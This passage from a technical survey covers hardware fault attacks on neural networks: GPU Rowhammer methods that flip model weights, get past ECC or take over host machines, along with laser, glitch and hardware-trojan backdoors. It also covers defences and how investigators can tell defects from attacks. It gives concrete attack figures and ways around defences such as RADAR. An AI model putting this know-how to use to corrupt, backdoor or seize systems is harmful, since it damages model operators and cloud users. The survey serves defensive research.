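| Model | Undamaged | GPUHammer, one flipped weight bit | GPUBreach, one disabled instruction |
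|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.3% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.9% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The GPUHammer column uses the first cell from the previous table. Both attacks reduced the models' accuracy to that of random guessing among a thousand classes, but by different means. In GPUBreach, the hardware fault only made it possible to alter a program, and the altered program caused the accuracy loss. The models still produced valid class labels, and their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have detected the attack. The attacker needs to know the victim's software versions but does not need to know the model.

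The effect depended on which instruction was changed, just as it depends on which bit is changed in a weight. The library contained 5,436 candidate instructions, and in 1,000 attempts, changing a random one never lowered accuracy across all the models.

Lin and colleagues also used GPUBreach to read the weights of a language model from a running server. Nearly all the simulated bit searches assume the attacker has these weights. With read and write access to the whole card, an attacker could copy a private model, find its weak points and change them directly, even if Rowhammer could not flip the cells that store them. The researchers did not carry out this combined attack.

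The attackers then took control of the host computer through flaws in Nvidia's driver software, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits how much of the host's memory a device can reach.

The other two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, demonstrated system takeover rather than a loss of model accuracy. Both can reach the host only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

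*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, provides the best evidence on how common vulnerable cards are. They found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards from the same generation as the one in GPUHammer, but on none of eight newer RTX 6000 cards. GPUHammer's result was therefore not peculiar to one faulty card. The vulnerable cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Once the researchers had found a usable flip, their program gained access to all of the host's memory in 63 seconds on average.

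The results also suggest a risk to untested models. In one comparison, 347 of 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1, which is the harmful direction for a top exponent bit.

Wan, in *GeForge*, reports flips on another model, the RTX 3060, and access to both GPU and host memory from a single flip.

### How GPUThor gets past error correction

The earlier GPU attacks all required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that produces so many bit flips that some fall too close together for ECC to correct.

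With ECC off, the researchers tested four banks on each of four workstation cards. They compare their results with the counts from the earlier papers:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
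| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

On the A6000, finding a usable bit flip and taking over the machine took nearly 22 hours with the GPUHammer method and about a minute with GPUThor.

Nvidia has not published the details of its error-correcting code. From the errors they observed, Lin and colleagues infer that it protects each block of 16 bytes separately, correcting one flip and detecting two. If *n* flips land at random among *B* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

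*n*² / (2*B*)

On the A5000, 94,389 flips spread at random over about 16.8 million blocks would give an expected 266 double flips, where two flips fall in the same block. The researchers found 306, so chance explains most of them, and the weakness in ECC comes mainly from the number of flips. Because double flips increase with the square of the number of flips, ECC looked safe against the earlier attacks, which caused far fewer flips. At GPUHammer's rate, a whole A6000 would have had about a 1 in 11,000 chance of containing even one double flip.

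The researchers then turned ECC on, which they could do only on the A6000 because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. The A6000 is therefore the only card on which the paper demonstrates that the attack can take over the host computer with ECC enabled, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says this happened on all four. For the other three, the paper shows that double flips occurred with ECC off, which makes a successful attack plausible.

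The four A6000 banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three bits had flipped in one block, and the hardware flipped a fourth while trying to correct the error.

Double flips also helped the attacker, even though ECC detected them. Programs on the GPU could keep using the wrong data for about 10 milliseconds before the system stopped them, which was long enough to take over the host if the IOMMU was off. With the triple flip, the takeover worked even with the IOMMU on. In both cases, the preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes. The researchers assumed that the attacker was the card's only user, so they did not test an attack on another customer's model.

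With ECC on, the most common effect would be lost time, because an uncorrectable error stops every program on these cards and forces a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud machine would be unavailable 22.7% of the time, assuming about one error per hour of attack and a recovery time of 0.3 hours. After nine such errors in one bank, the A6000 flagged itself as eligible for replacement, so an attack can look like a failing part. The study did not measure model accuracy.

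Silent damage to weights would be much rarer. One case in four banks suggests around 100 on the whole card, though an estimate from a single event is very uncertain. A 16-byte block holds eight FP16 weights. If a silent error changes four bits at random positions, the chance that at least one is a top exponent bit is

1 − (15/16)^4 ≈ 23%

An attacker who relied on silent bit flips would therefore have few places to target, but one who has taken over the machine can change or replace the model without flipping any more bits.

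### Lasers, glitches and altered chips

Other physical attacks disturb the calculation or the chip itself and don't depend on weak memory cells. In *Practical Fault Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Breier, Hou and colleagues aimed a laser at a small chip while it calculated activation functions such as ReLU and sigmoid. They showed that faults in a hidden layer could make a network misclassify its input. Their exploratory study examined a network's building blocks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a full-size model would lose.

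Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used a laser to carry out a version of the bit-flip attack on a microcontroller, a simple processor used in household devices. They first simulated the attack to select the most sensitive bits, because trying every position with the laser would have taken too long.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) showed that glitches can affect larger models in *Imperceptible Misclassification Attack on Deep Learning Accelerator by Glitch Injection*. They disturbed the clock of a reprogrammable chip running nine ImageNet classifiers. Without knowing anything about the models, they made eight of the nine misclassify more than 98% of images by glitching 10% of the clock cycles. When they knew the model and its inputs, they made ResNet50 misclassify every test image by glitching at most 1.7% of cycles. Knowing the model and its inputs reduced the number of faults needed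 by a factor of about six, a much smaller reduction than in attacks on stored integer weights. A glitch disturbs whatever the chip is calculating at the time, so even a badly timed one can corrupt many values.

Attackers can sometimes cause a voltage glitch without physical access to the chip. In *DeepStrike* (2021), Luo, Gongye and colleagues considered a reprogrammable chip shared by two cloud customers. The attacker's circuit caused dips in the shared power supply, which made the victim's network misclassify images. The attack requires that customers can load their own circuit designs, which they can't do on an ordinary GPU.

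Research on altered chips has mostly used simulations or reprogrammable hardware, because manufacturing a malicious chip is expensive. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) simulated circuits that changed the output of a few neurons when a chosen input appeared. On handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to produce the answer the attacker wanted, while results on ordinary test images stayed normal.

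In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) added a hidden circuit to a commercial accelerator design. When the chip ran a particular traffic-sign classifier, the circuit replaced 30 of the model's weights, causing it to misread signs that carried the attacker's mark. The change enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by only 0.24% and did not slow it down. The stored model was unaltered, so inspecting the file would not reveal the attack. The attacker would have to alter the design before the customer received it and know in advance which model the customer would run.

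### How practical the attacks are

Rowhammer is the most practical of these methods because it requires the least access. The easiest target for damaging a model is a workstation card with GDDR6 memory and ECC off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

GPUHammer also requires the attacker and the victim to share a GPU, with their data in the same memory bank. Many customers rent a whole GPU, and Nvidia's system for dividing one card among several users can block the attack by keeping their memory apart. The takeover attacks also work on a machine with a single owner. An unprivileged program, installed for instance as part of a software package, could use them to gain full control of the machine.

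The largest models usually train and run on data-centre cards with HBM, and none of these attacks has flipped a bit on such a card. GPUHammer failed on the A100, and GPUThor failed on the A30 and on several newer cards with GDDR6 or the related GDDR6X memory. These results are only moderately reassuring, because the GPUThor tests covered just one gigabyte on each card where the attack failed, and Lin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that flipped bits in an older generation of HBM. The A6000 seemed to resist Rowhammer fairly well in 2025, but a better method produced about 7,000 times as many flips a year later.

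The accuracy measurements also come only from image classifiers and, in DeepHammer, speech recognition. The GPUBreach paper mentions earlier work that used bit flips on a GPU to make language models answer harmful requests, but that is not a general loss of accuracy. The simulations predict that one flip can reduce a large language model to guessing, but nobody seems to have shown this on physical GPU memory.

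Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls this kind of attack complex and "largely theoretical". That is a fair description of the threat to a large training run on HBM cards, but less so for an A6000 with ECC off, where the takeover takes about a minute and researchers have published working code for an earlier version of the attack.

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on ECC, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. According to the GPUBreach paper, Nvidia warned in its notice that cards from several generations, including data-centre models, may be affected. When the researchers reported GPUBreach in November 2025, Nvidia replied that it might update the notice. They reported GPUThor in April 2026, and Nvidia asked them not to publish until 25 August. Nvidia issued a new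 security notice on 21 August, and The Next Web reported that the attack code would be released on 15 November.

No publicly known attack outside research seems to have used these methods on a model, but such an attack might leave little evidence. Reloading the model erases a flipped weight, and an operator who saw accuracy collapse and then recover after a restart would probably suspect a software error first.

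## Which protections work, and how to tell a defect from an attack

A protection that stops accidental faults can fail against an attacker, and at least one defence against attacks makes random faults worse. Each method detects a particular kind of error in a particular place, such as the stored weights, a matrix multiplication or a training update, and misses errors of other kinds or in other places.

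### Error-correcting codes and range limits

ECC is usually the first protection to turn on, because many server cards already include it. The common scheme takes up 12.5% more storage. It corrects a single bit flip whatever the cause, but it can fail when several flips fall close together, as in the GPUThor attack, and it doesn't protect against arithmetic errors. In the ByteDance cases that Zheng and colleagues studied, ECC protected CPU and GPU memory, and the wrong values came from elsewhere.

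Range limits, such as gradient clipping, cap or reject values outside their normal range. They add almost no overhead and work best on floating-point numbers, where the worst random flips produce enormous values. Xia and colleagues also tested two alarms that add very little overhead during training, one for jumps in the loss and one for infinities and NaNs. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, either alarm kept a Llama model from breaking down, but the final perplexity was still about 12% too high. The alarms made practically no difference when each fault corrupted ten numbers.

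Range limits are weak against bit flips chosen by an attacker. A flipped 8-bit integer still lies between −128 and 127, so a check on the format's range cannot catch it. With floating-point weights, an attacker can choose flips that keep the values within the layer's usual range, as *SBFA* does.

### Checks on stored weights

An operator can also compare the weights in memory with a stored summary of the correct ones. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, proposed an early version for 8-bit image classifiers. It divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum *M*, and keeps two bits:

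⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Flipping the top bit of one weight changes *M* by 128, so the first bit changes. Two top-bit flips in the same direction change *M* by 256, which leaves the first bit alone but changes the second. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, and the check misses them. To make such pairs hard to arrange, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights in the sum, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

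RADAR stores two check bits for each group of weights, and the chip recalculates them whenever it loads the group. If they don't match, the chip sets the whole group to zero, which does little harm because most weights are already close to zero. In attacks that flipped ten chosen bits in ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of about 9.6 flips. The attacks cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%, and zeroing the damaged groups brought it back to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512. In a simulation, the check added less than 1% to the running time. The stored bits took up 5.6 KB with groups of 512, the size that gave the lower accuracy.

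Liu and Chen later tested RADAR and several other defences on language models. One of the defences, FaR, reroutes part of the work of important weights through unimportant ones. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The random flips hit 3 in every 10,000 bits. In the unprotected model, one flip had caused a collapse, and the third column shows how many flips an attacker who knew the defence needed to reproduce it.

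| Defence | Random trials that collapsed | Flips to reproduce a known collapse | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1 | none |
| FaR | 0% | 6 | 118% |
| RADAR | 100% | 2 | 123% |
| QuaRot rotation | 0% | 12,341 | 5.6% |
| Rotated Robustness | 0% | 6,133 | 4.8% |

RADAR did worse than no defence at all under random flips because it repairs damage by setting every weight in a failed group to zero. A group of 512 weights would contain 1.2 flips on average, and roughly a quarter of all groups should fail the check. Zeroing a quarter of a model's weights does far more harm than the flips usually would. Very few groups would fail at natural flip rates, so this result applies mainly to heavy damage rather than ordinary use.

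The attacker beat RADAR by adding a second bit flip in the same group that restored the sum. This attacker knew the grouping and the key, which Li, Rakin and colleagues had assumed to be secret, so RADAR's protection against such pairs depends on keeping them secret. RADAR's overhead was high when the model generated tokens one at a time. Generating a token takes little arithmetic compared with the number of weights the GPU must read, so checking every weight takes up a large share of the time. When the model read a long prompt, RADAR added only 4.4% to the running time.

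A newer method, LM-Fix, runs a fixed test input through a language model and compares the result with a stored answer. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) object that one fixed input may not use every weight, so an attacker who knows the input could choose bit flips that the test would miss. This is plausible, but they did not carry out such an attack. They also put LM-Fix's extra memory use at up to 5%.

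A cryptographic hash of all the weights would close these gaps, since almost any change to them changes the hash. Li, Rakin and colleagues rejected standard hashes as too slow to run continuously, and if the checks are only occasional, an attacker can strike between them. No check on weights would reveal an attack like GPUBreach, which altered the software that uses the weights.

### Rotating the weights

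Liu and Chen's own defence, Rotated Robustness, makes each flip less harmful instead of trying to detect it. They had traced collapses to weights that multiply an unusually large activation, so they spread that activation over many positions. The method relies on a matrix *Q* that rotates a list of numbers without changing its length. Because *QQ*ᵀ leaves everything unchanged,

*XW* = (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*)

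The operator calculates *Q*ᵀ*W* once and stores it in place of the weights. The GPU rotates the activations as the model runs. The output is the same apart from rounding.

The simplest rotation turns the pair (*a*, 0) into (*a*/√2, *a*/√2). Nine rounds spread one value over 512 positions and divide its size by √512, or about 23. In OPT-125M, the activation of about 6 would contribute about 0.27 to each position. A flip that moves a weight by 0.5 would then change that activation's contribution to the output by about 0.13 instead of 3.

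With protection, none of the four models tested with random flips collapsed in 1,000 trials. This is clear evidence of a benefit for Qwen2.5-7B, which had collapsed 34 times without it. The other three had collapsed only once or twice, so zero collapses could be luck, but their worst results also improved greatly. For Llama-2-7B, the highest perplexity fell from 934 to 6.4.

Liu and Chen also ran Rakin and colleagues' search on eight models, repeating it for each defence to look for new weak points. Without protection, between 2 and 18 flips pushed perplexity above 100. With Rotated Robustness, two small models took 79 and 99 flips to exceed that perplexity, and the other six were still below it after 100 flips. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 71.5% on a selection of MMLU questions after 100 flips, close to its normal score.

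The defence increases the time to read a prompt by 5.2% to 14.1% and the time to generate each token by 0.5% to 9.8%. It also needs up to 0.6% more storage. QuaRot, a rotation designed to help compress models, protected the larger models about as well, so some compressed models may already have part of this protection.

### Average damage and attackers who look for gaps

A defence can nearly eliminate the average damage from random faults and still let an attacker ruin the model with one flip. Judging from the scan of OPT-125M, about 180 of its bits could each ruin the model. If a defence made 179 of them harmless, sparse random flips would cause collapses about 180 times less often, but an attacker who searched the protected model could still find and flip the remaining bit.

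A fair test therefore has to let the attacker search again after the operator installs the defence, as Liu and Chen's repeated search does. In their other test, the attacker knew every detail of the defence, and recreating one particular error in the rotated weights required between 1,906 and 12,197 flips in each of three models. These large counts are weaker evidence for the defence than they appear, because a different error might do as much harm with far fewer flips. Liu and Chen say that their figures are not a lower limit for all attacks.

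An attacker could also avoid the protected weights. Rotated Robustness doesn't cover normalisation values, word embeddings or the scales that many integer weights share, and the tests did not allow flips in any of these. *SBFA* could ruin every 8-bit model tested with one flip when its search included values kept in floating point. Nobody seems to have tried that search on a rotated model, but those values are the obvious first target.

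### Checksummed matrix multiplication

The methods above protect stored numbers. Checksummed matrix multiplication tests the arithmetic itself, by comparing sums over the result with sums predicted from the inputs. Take the product

| *A* | *B* | *C* = *AB* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 50 |

1. Add up each row of *B*, which gives 11 and 15.
2. Multiply *A* by these two sums. The first result is 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and the second is 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
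3. Add up each row of *C*. The sums are 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93, so they match.

If the chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 and the check fails. The same check on the columns predicts sums of 62 and 72, but the faulty result gives 62 and 76. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and subtracting 4 corrects it. The row check alone would miss two errors in one row that cancel out.

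Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications, while checking the result with checksums takes a few times *n*² operations. At *n* = 4,096, the check adds less than 0.1% extra arithmetic. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU has to read the matrices again and start extra small calculations. Xia and colleagues measured overheads of 7.65% and 36.7% on two models for ATTNChecker, which applies checksums only to attention.

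In practice, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a tolerance. Ma and colleagues used

*k* × *u* × ‖*A*‖ × ‖*B*‖

where *k* is the number of products in each sum, *u* is the rounding error of the number format, and ‖ ‖ here means the largest row total when all entries count as positive. They added this check to every linear layer and trained an eight-layer model on their defective machines in 32-bit precision. It raised frequent alarms only on Node 14. On the other machines, all of which had failed the provider's tests, it raised few or none. When they ran it in bfloat16, the format they used for the rest of their training experiments, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

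They suggest that the errors may have been smaller than the tolerance, that the check may have reduced the load that triggers the defects, or that the errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

A rough calculation supports the first explanation. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with random entries of typical sizes *a* and *b*, the tolerance in 32-bit precision is about 4,096*ab*, while a typical entry of the product is about 64*ab*. A single wrong entry would have to be off by about 64 times its usual size to raise an alarm. Zheng and colleagues provide some support for the third explanation, since the units for complex mathematical functions failed more often in their GPUs than the units for matrix multiplication. The experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, but it shows that good results with large injected errors don't carry over to real defects.

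### Repeating suspect steps

If the software is deterministic, healthy hardware always gives identical results, so comparing repeated calculations requires no tolerance. Repeating everything would double the computation, so most methods repeat only selected parts.

Altenbernd and colleagues watch the size of the weight updates. At each step *t*, their program calculates *R*, the root-mean-square update in whichever group of weights is changing most. It repeats the step if

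|*R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁| > *μ* / (*α* √Δ*G*)

where *μ* is the average change in *R* early in training, *α* sets the sensitivity, and Δ*G* is any increase in the gradient norm. A sudden jump in the gradient therefore makes the alarm more sensitive. The program also repeats any step whose gradient norm is infinite or NaN.

With *α* at 0.05, the detector raised no false alarms in fault-free runs and slowed training by about 1% or less. In runs with injected faults, the final loss returned to its fault-free value for all three model sizes, whereas it was 0.08 to 0.12 higher without the detector. However, the researchers switched the faults off when repeating a step, so the test shows that the detector finds harmful updates but not that a defective GPU would compute the step correctly on a second try.

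TrainSDC, the method of Xia and colleagues, combines three protections:

- It calculates queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, because errors there do lasting harm but are hard to see later.
- It measures how much selected attention and feed-forward steps change the size of the running total, and compares each GPU with the others. If one stands out, all of them repeat the step.
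- It multiplies gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass, so that most exponent flips shrink them.

The researchers compared it with their own versions of earlier methods. The table shows how much a Llama 3.2-1B model's final loss increased when each fault corrupted 10 or 100,000 numbers. Yu and colleagues' detector learns to recognise faults from training statistics.

| Method | Slowdown, Llama / Qwen3 | Loss increase, 10 numbers | Loss increase, 100,000 numbers |
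|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.017 | training failed |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65% / 36.7% | 0.018 | 0.107 |
| Yu and colleagues | 13.5% / 5.6% | 0.017 | 0.094 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 12.1% / 11.2% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | under 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

TrainSDC did best by a wide margin, but its designers also chose the faults and implemented the competing methods. The slowdown they measured for Altenbernd and colleagues' detector is more than ten times the original figure, so the implementation matters. The faults were also transient and did not recur when TrainSDC repeated a computation.

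Scaling the gradients provided most of the protection against small faults. On its own, it reduced the loss increase in the Llama model from 0.017 to 0.0003. The comparison between GPUs was less sensitive. It caught 35% of small faults and 85% of large ones in the Llama model, and 15% and 67% in the Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

Xia and colleagues chose a gradient scaling factor of 2^15 to minimise the expected damage from a random exponent flip. But the top exponent bit of a gradient of one millionth is 0 both before and after scaling, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 2^128 either way. Scaling therefore doesn't reduce the damage from an attacker who can choose that bit, although a check for extreme gradients would probably catch so large an error.

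Many large training runs save memory by discarding activations after the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks for errors by comparing the two results, which reduces the extra computation that checking requires. If the forward pass is one unit of work, the backward pass is about two, so a run that recalculates activations already does four units per step instead of three. Duplicating the backward pass as well would bring the total to six, an increase of 50% instead of 100%. SpareTrain also uses time when the GPU would otherwise be idle, which should reduce the slowdown further.

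*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a detector that ByteDance has used in production. A lightweight sensor checks for signs of corruption, and a more exact test then confirms or rejects them. Over 35 million GPU hours, AEGIS identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86%. That is about 17,000 GPU hours of checking per incident, or roughly an hour of a run on 16,000 GPUs. This overhead seems reasonable, since tracking down a single fault by hand can take days. These results are the strongest evidence that a detector works on real defects, though the count of detected incidents doesn't include any that AEGIS missed.

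### Why a repeat can give the same wrong answer

Suppose a defect affects a share *p* of the runs of some calculation and always produces the same wrong value. Two runs on the defective chip disagree with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

while a run on the defective chip and one on a healthy chip disagree with probability *p*. If the defect appears in 1% of runs, repeating on the same chip works about as well as using another one. If it appears every time, the two wrong results always match and the check finds nothing. In Zheng and colleagues' replays, the share ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in 100 million on others, so neither case is just theoretical.

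Altenbernd and colleagues expect a repeated computation to usually give a different result, because a GPU may run it on different circuits the second time. Repeating would help if only one of many identical circuits is defective, but not if the fault is in a part that all the work passes through or in a stored weight, which both runs would read. An attacker who is still active could also corrupt the repeat.

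Ma and colleagues propose, but did not test, a "shadow replica", an extra group of chips that repeats the work of a different worker at each step and compares the gradients. With 1,000 workers, this would add only about 0.1% to the hardware. But the replica would check each worker only once every 1,000 steps, so a defect that appears in 1% of steps would go unnoticed for 100,000 steps on average.

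Almost none of these training protections has faced a deliberate attack, although averaging rules such as Krum do assume a hostile worker.

### Fleet tests, replay and quarantine

Data-centre operators also test machines before and between jobs and quarantine any that fail until someone repairs them. This works against defects because a defective chip stays defective. It doesn't help against radiation, and an attacker can move to another machine.

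Testing new machines is not enough. At ByteDance, tests before deployment found only 25% of the defective GPUs. Another 25% showed their first error within two months, another 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. Standard stress tests, which repeat artificial calculations, also missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many errors appeared only with particular data.

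Zheng and colleagues therefore replay the real job that went wrong. Their system, SDCHunter, first splits the cluster into two halves that process identical data from the same saved state, and compares their results at the boundaries between groups of layers. This slows the run by 3% and narrows the fault to a small group of GPUs, usually within hours. Training can then continue without that group. Next, the system replays the step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the defective GPU, within about another hour.

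Replay requires deterministic software, but this changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. SDCHunter has dealt with 40 incidents. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar bit-by-bit comparison to find where hardware or a software bug first makes two training runs diverge.

Replay is less useful for rare errors, because an error that appears in a share *p* of replays takes about 3/*p* attempts to reproduce with 95% confidence. Zheng and colleagues estimate that ordinary replay would need 2.9% of the training run's total compute to diagnose a GPU that fails in 1% of attempts, and nearly three times the run's total compute to diagnose one that fails in 0.01% of attempts.

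### Telling a defect from an attack

Nobody seems to have tested whether investigators can tell accidental faults from malicious ones in a mixed set. The evidence comes from separate studies of defects and attacks, so most of the comparison between them is inference.

| Trace | What studies have measured | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recur on one device | Defective GPUs fail again in offline replays | Errors from an attack stop once the device is isolated |
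| Errors depend on heat or load | Defective machines made fewer errors under lighter load | Errors from an attack follow the attacker's activity |
| Entries in the ECC log | Defective arithmetic leaves none, while Rowhammer leaves many if ECC is on | A sudden burst on a healthy card suggests Rowhammer |
| Flips only in harmful bits | Search programs pick top bits 91% to 100% of the time in two 8-bit classifiers | The same pattern in a damaged model suggests an attack |
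| A hostile job shares the hardware | GPUHammer requires one | A suspicious job at the time of the fault was responsible |

Comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy is probably the most useful first step. If they match, the fault lies in the calculation or the software, which suggests a defective chip, a glitch attack or an altered program. If they differ, the possible causes include Rowhammer, radiation, failing memory and a bad copy of the file.

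Errors that recur on one device can come from a defect or from a repeated Rowhammer attack, because the memory cells that Rowhammer can flip stay in the same place. Replaying the job with no other programs running would help tell them apart, since only a defect should eventually cause the error again. However, a replay without errors is weak evidence against a very rare defect.

A heavy load can also point to either a defect or an attack. *LLM-PRISM* notes that heavy training can activate defects that factory tests miss, but a Rowhammer program also puts a heavy load on memory. High temperature isn't a reliable sign of a defect either, since Zheng and colleagues found that thermal monitoring missed their defective GPUs.

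ECC logs are mainly useful for separating memory faults from arithmetic faults. A failing memory chip and a Rowhammer attack can both produce logged errors, and the errors GPUThor induced led a card to flag itself for replacement. If ECC is off, the log is empty whatever the cause.

The pattern of flips could be the strongest evidence, but only when there are several. Li, Rakin and colleagues analysed 1,000 chosen flips in ResNet-18 and found that 913 hit the top bit of a weight, compared with about 125 expected by chance. If flips were random, the probability that ten would all hit top bits would be (1/8)^10, or about one in a billion. An investigator who found ten such flips could rule out radiation, but not a defective memory line that always corrupts the same bit position, so they would also have to check whether the affected weights are ones that an attacker's search program would choose.

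A single harmful flip is harder to interpret, because operators usually investigate only after accuracy has collapsed, and the flip they find will be harmful whatever caused it. The number of harmless flips found with it is better evidence of the cause. In an integer model like OPT-125M, perhaps one bit in four million is critical, so an accident that hit a critical bit would normally leave a great many harmless flips as well, and a lone critical flip would be suspicious. In a bfloat16 model like the one Ko and colleagues tested, about one random flip in 230 causes a collapse, so a lone critical flip would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

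Defects may also leave recognisable patterns in calculation results. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found errors that changed several bits at once and lined up with the groups of threads that a GPU runs together. Such a pattern would suggest a fault in the computing circuits rather than in memory, but it wouldn't rule out a voltage or clock glitch, which disturbs the same circuits.

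Evidence of a hostile job is the hardest to collect afterwards, since the job may have ended and its owner may have deleted the program. Most customers are harmless, so finding that another customer was using the card is only weak evidence of an attack. An attack is also possible when nobody else was using the card, because the malicious program could have arrived in a software package on the victim's own machine.

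A defect is a better first guess than an attack unless the pattern of bit flips is very unlikely to be accidental. The vast majority of known silent corruption in data centres comes from defects, and no publicly known attack outside research has damaged a model by causing such corruption.

### Locating damage and repairing it

Finding the damage is easier than finding its cause. BitFlipScope, a system by Karamat and colleagues, locates flipped weights in a language model with or without a clean copy of the model.

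Given a clean copy of the model, the program runs both versions on the same input and compares their internal results after each transformer block. The results are almost identical until the damaged block, where they suddenly diverge. The program then finds the damaged layer within that block and compares only that layer's weights one by one. For a model with 16 blocks, this reduced weight comparisons from 1.88 billion to about 17 million.

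One method can find a damaged block without a clean copy of the model. It slightly strengthens and weakens each block's contribution and measures the loss. Strengthening a damaged block raises the loss a lot, and weakening it lowers the loss. The loss changes much less for healthy blocks. The method found the right block in all four tests on a three-billion-parameter model and all four on an eight-billion-parameter model.

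The operator can then remove the damaged block's contribution. This raised the smaller model's MMLU accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the damage, and the larger model's from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69%. This is useful in an emergency, but losing 10 to 13 points is still serious. Replacing the damaged weights with a clean copy restored full accuracy every time.

Karamat and colleagues selected the flips with the search from *AttentionBreaker*, so every one did severe harm. A typical random flip would disturb the model much less, so the method that doesn't use a clean copy might miss it, though repairing it would also be less urgent.

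An operator can respond to a fault before knowing whether it was an accident or an attack. If bit flips have damaged the weights, an operator with a clean copy can reload it immediately, but should save the damaged weights first, because reloading erases the pattern of flips. If the weights are intact but the arithmetic is wrong, reloading won't help, and the job has to move to another chip.

The operator needs to know the cause to prevent the fault from recurring. Replacing a defective chip ends the problem, but after a Rowhammer attack, the attacker can try again on the new chip. If the attacker may have taken over the machine, the operator can no longer trust its software, logs or stored copies of the model.

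Whether a fault during training was accidental or malicious also affects how engineers should recover. After an accident, they can return to a checkpoint from before the first sign of trouble, although Zheng and colleagues estimate that a rare defect can contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone finds it. A backdoor planted through malicious faults may not affect the loss or ordinary test accuracy, so engineers can't rely on those measures to identify a safe checkpoint. If an attack is realistically possible, they would need to return to a checkpoint from before the attacker had access or retrain on hardware they trust.
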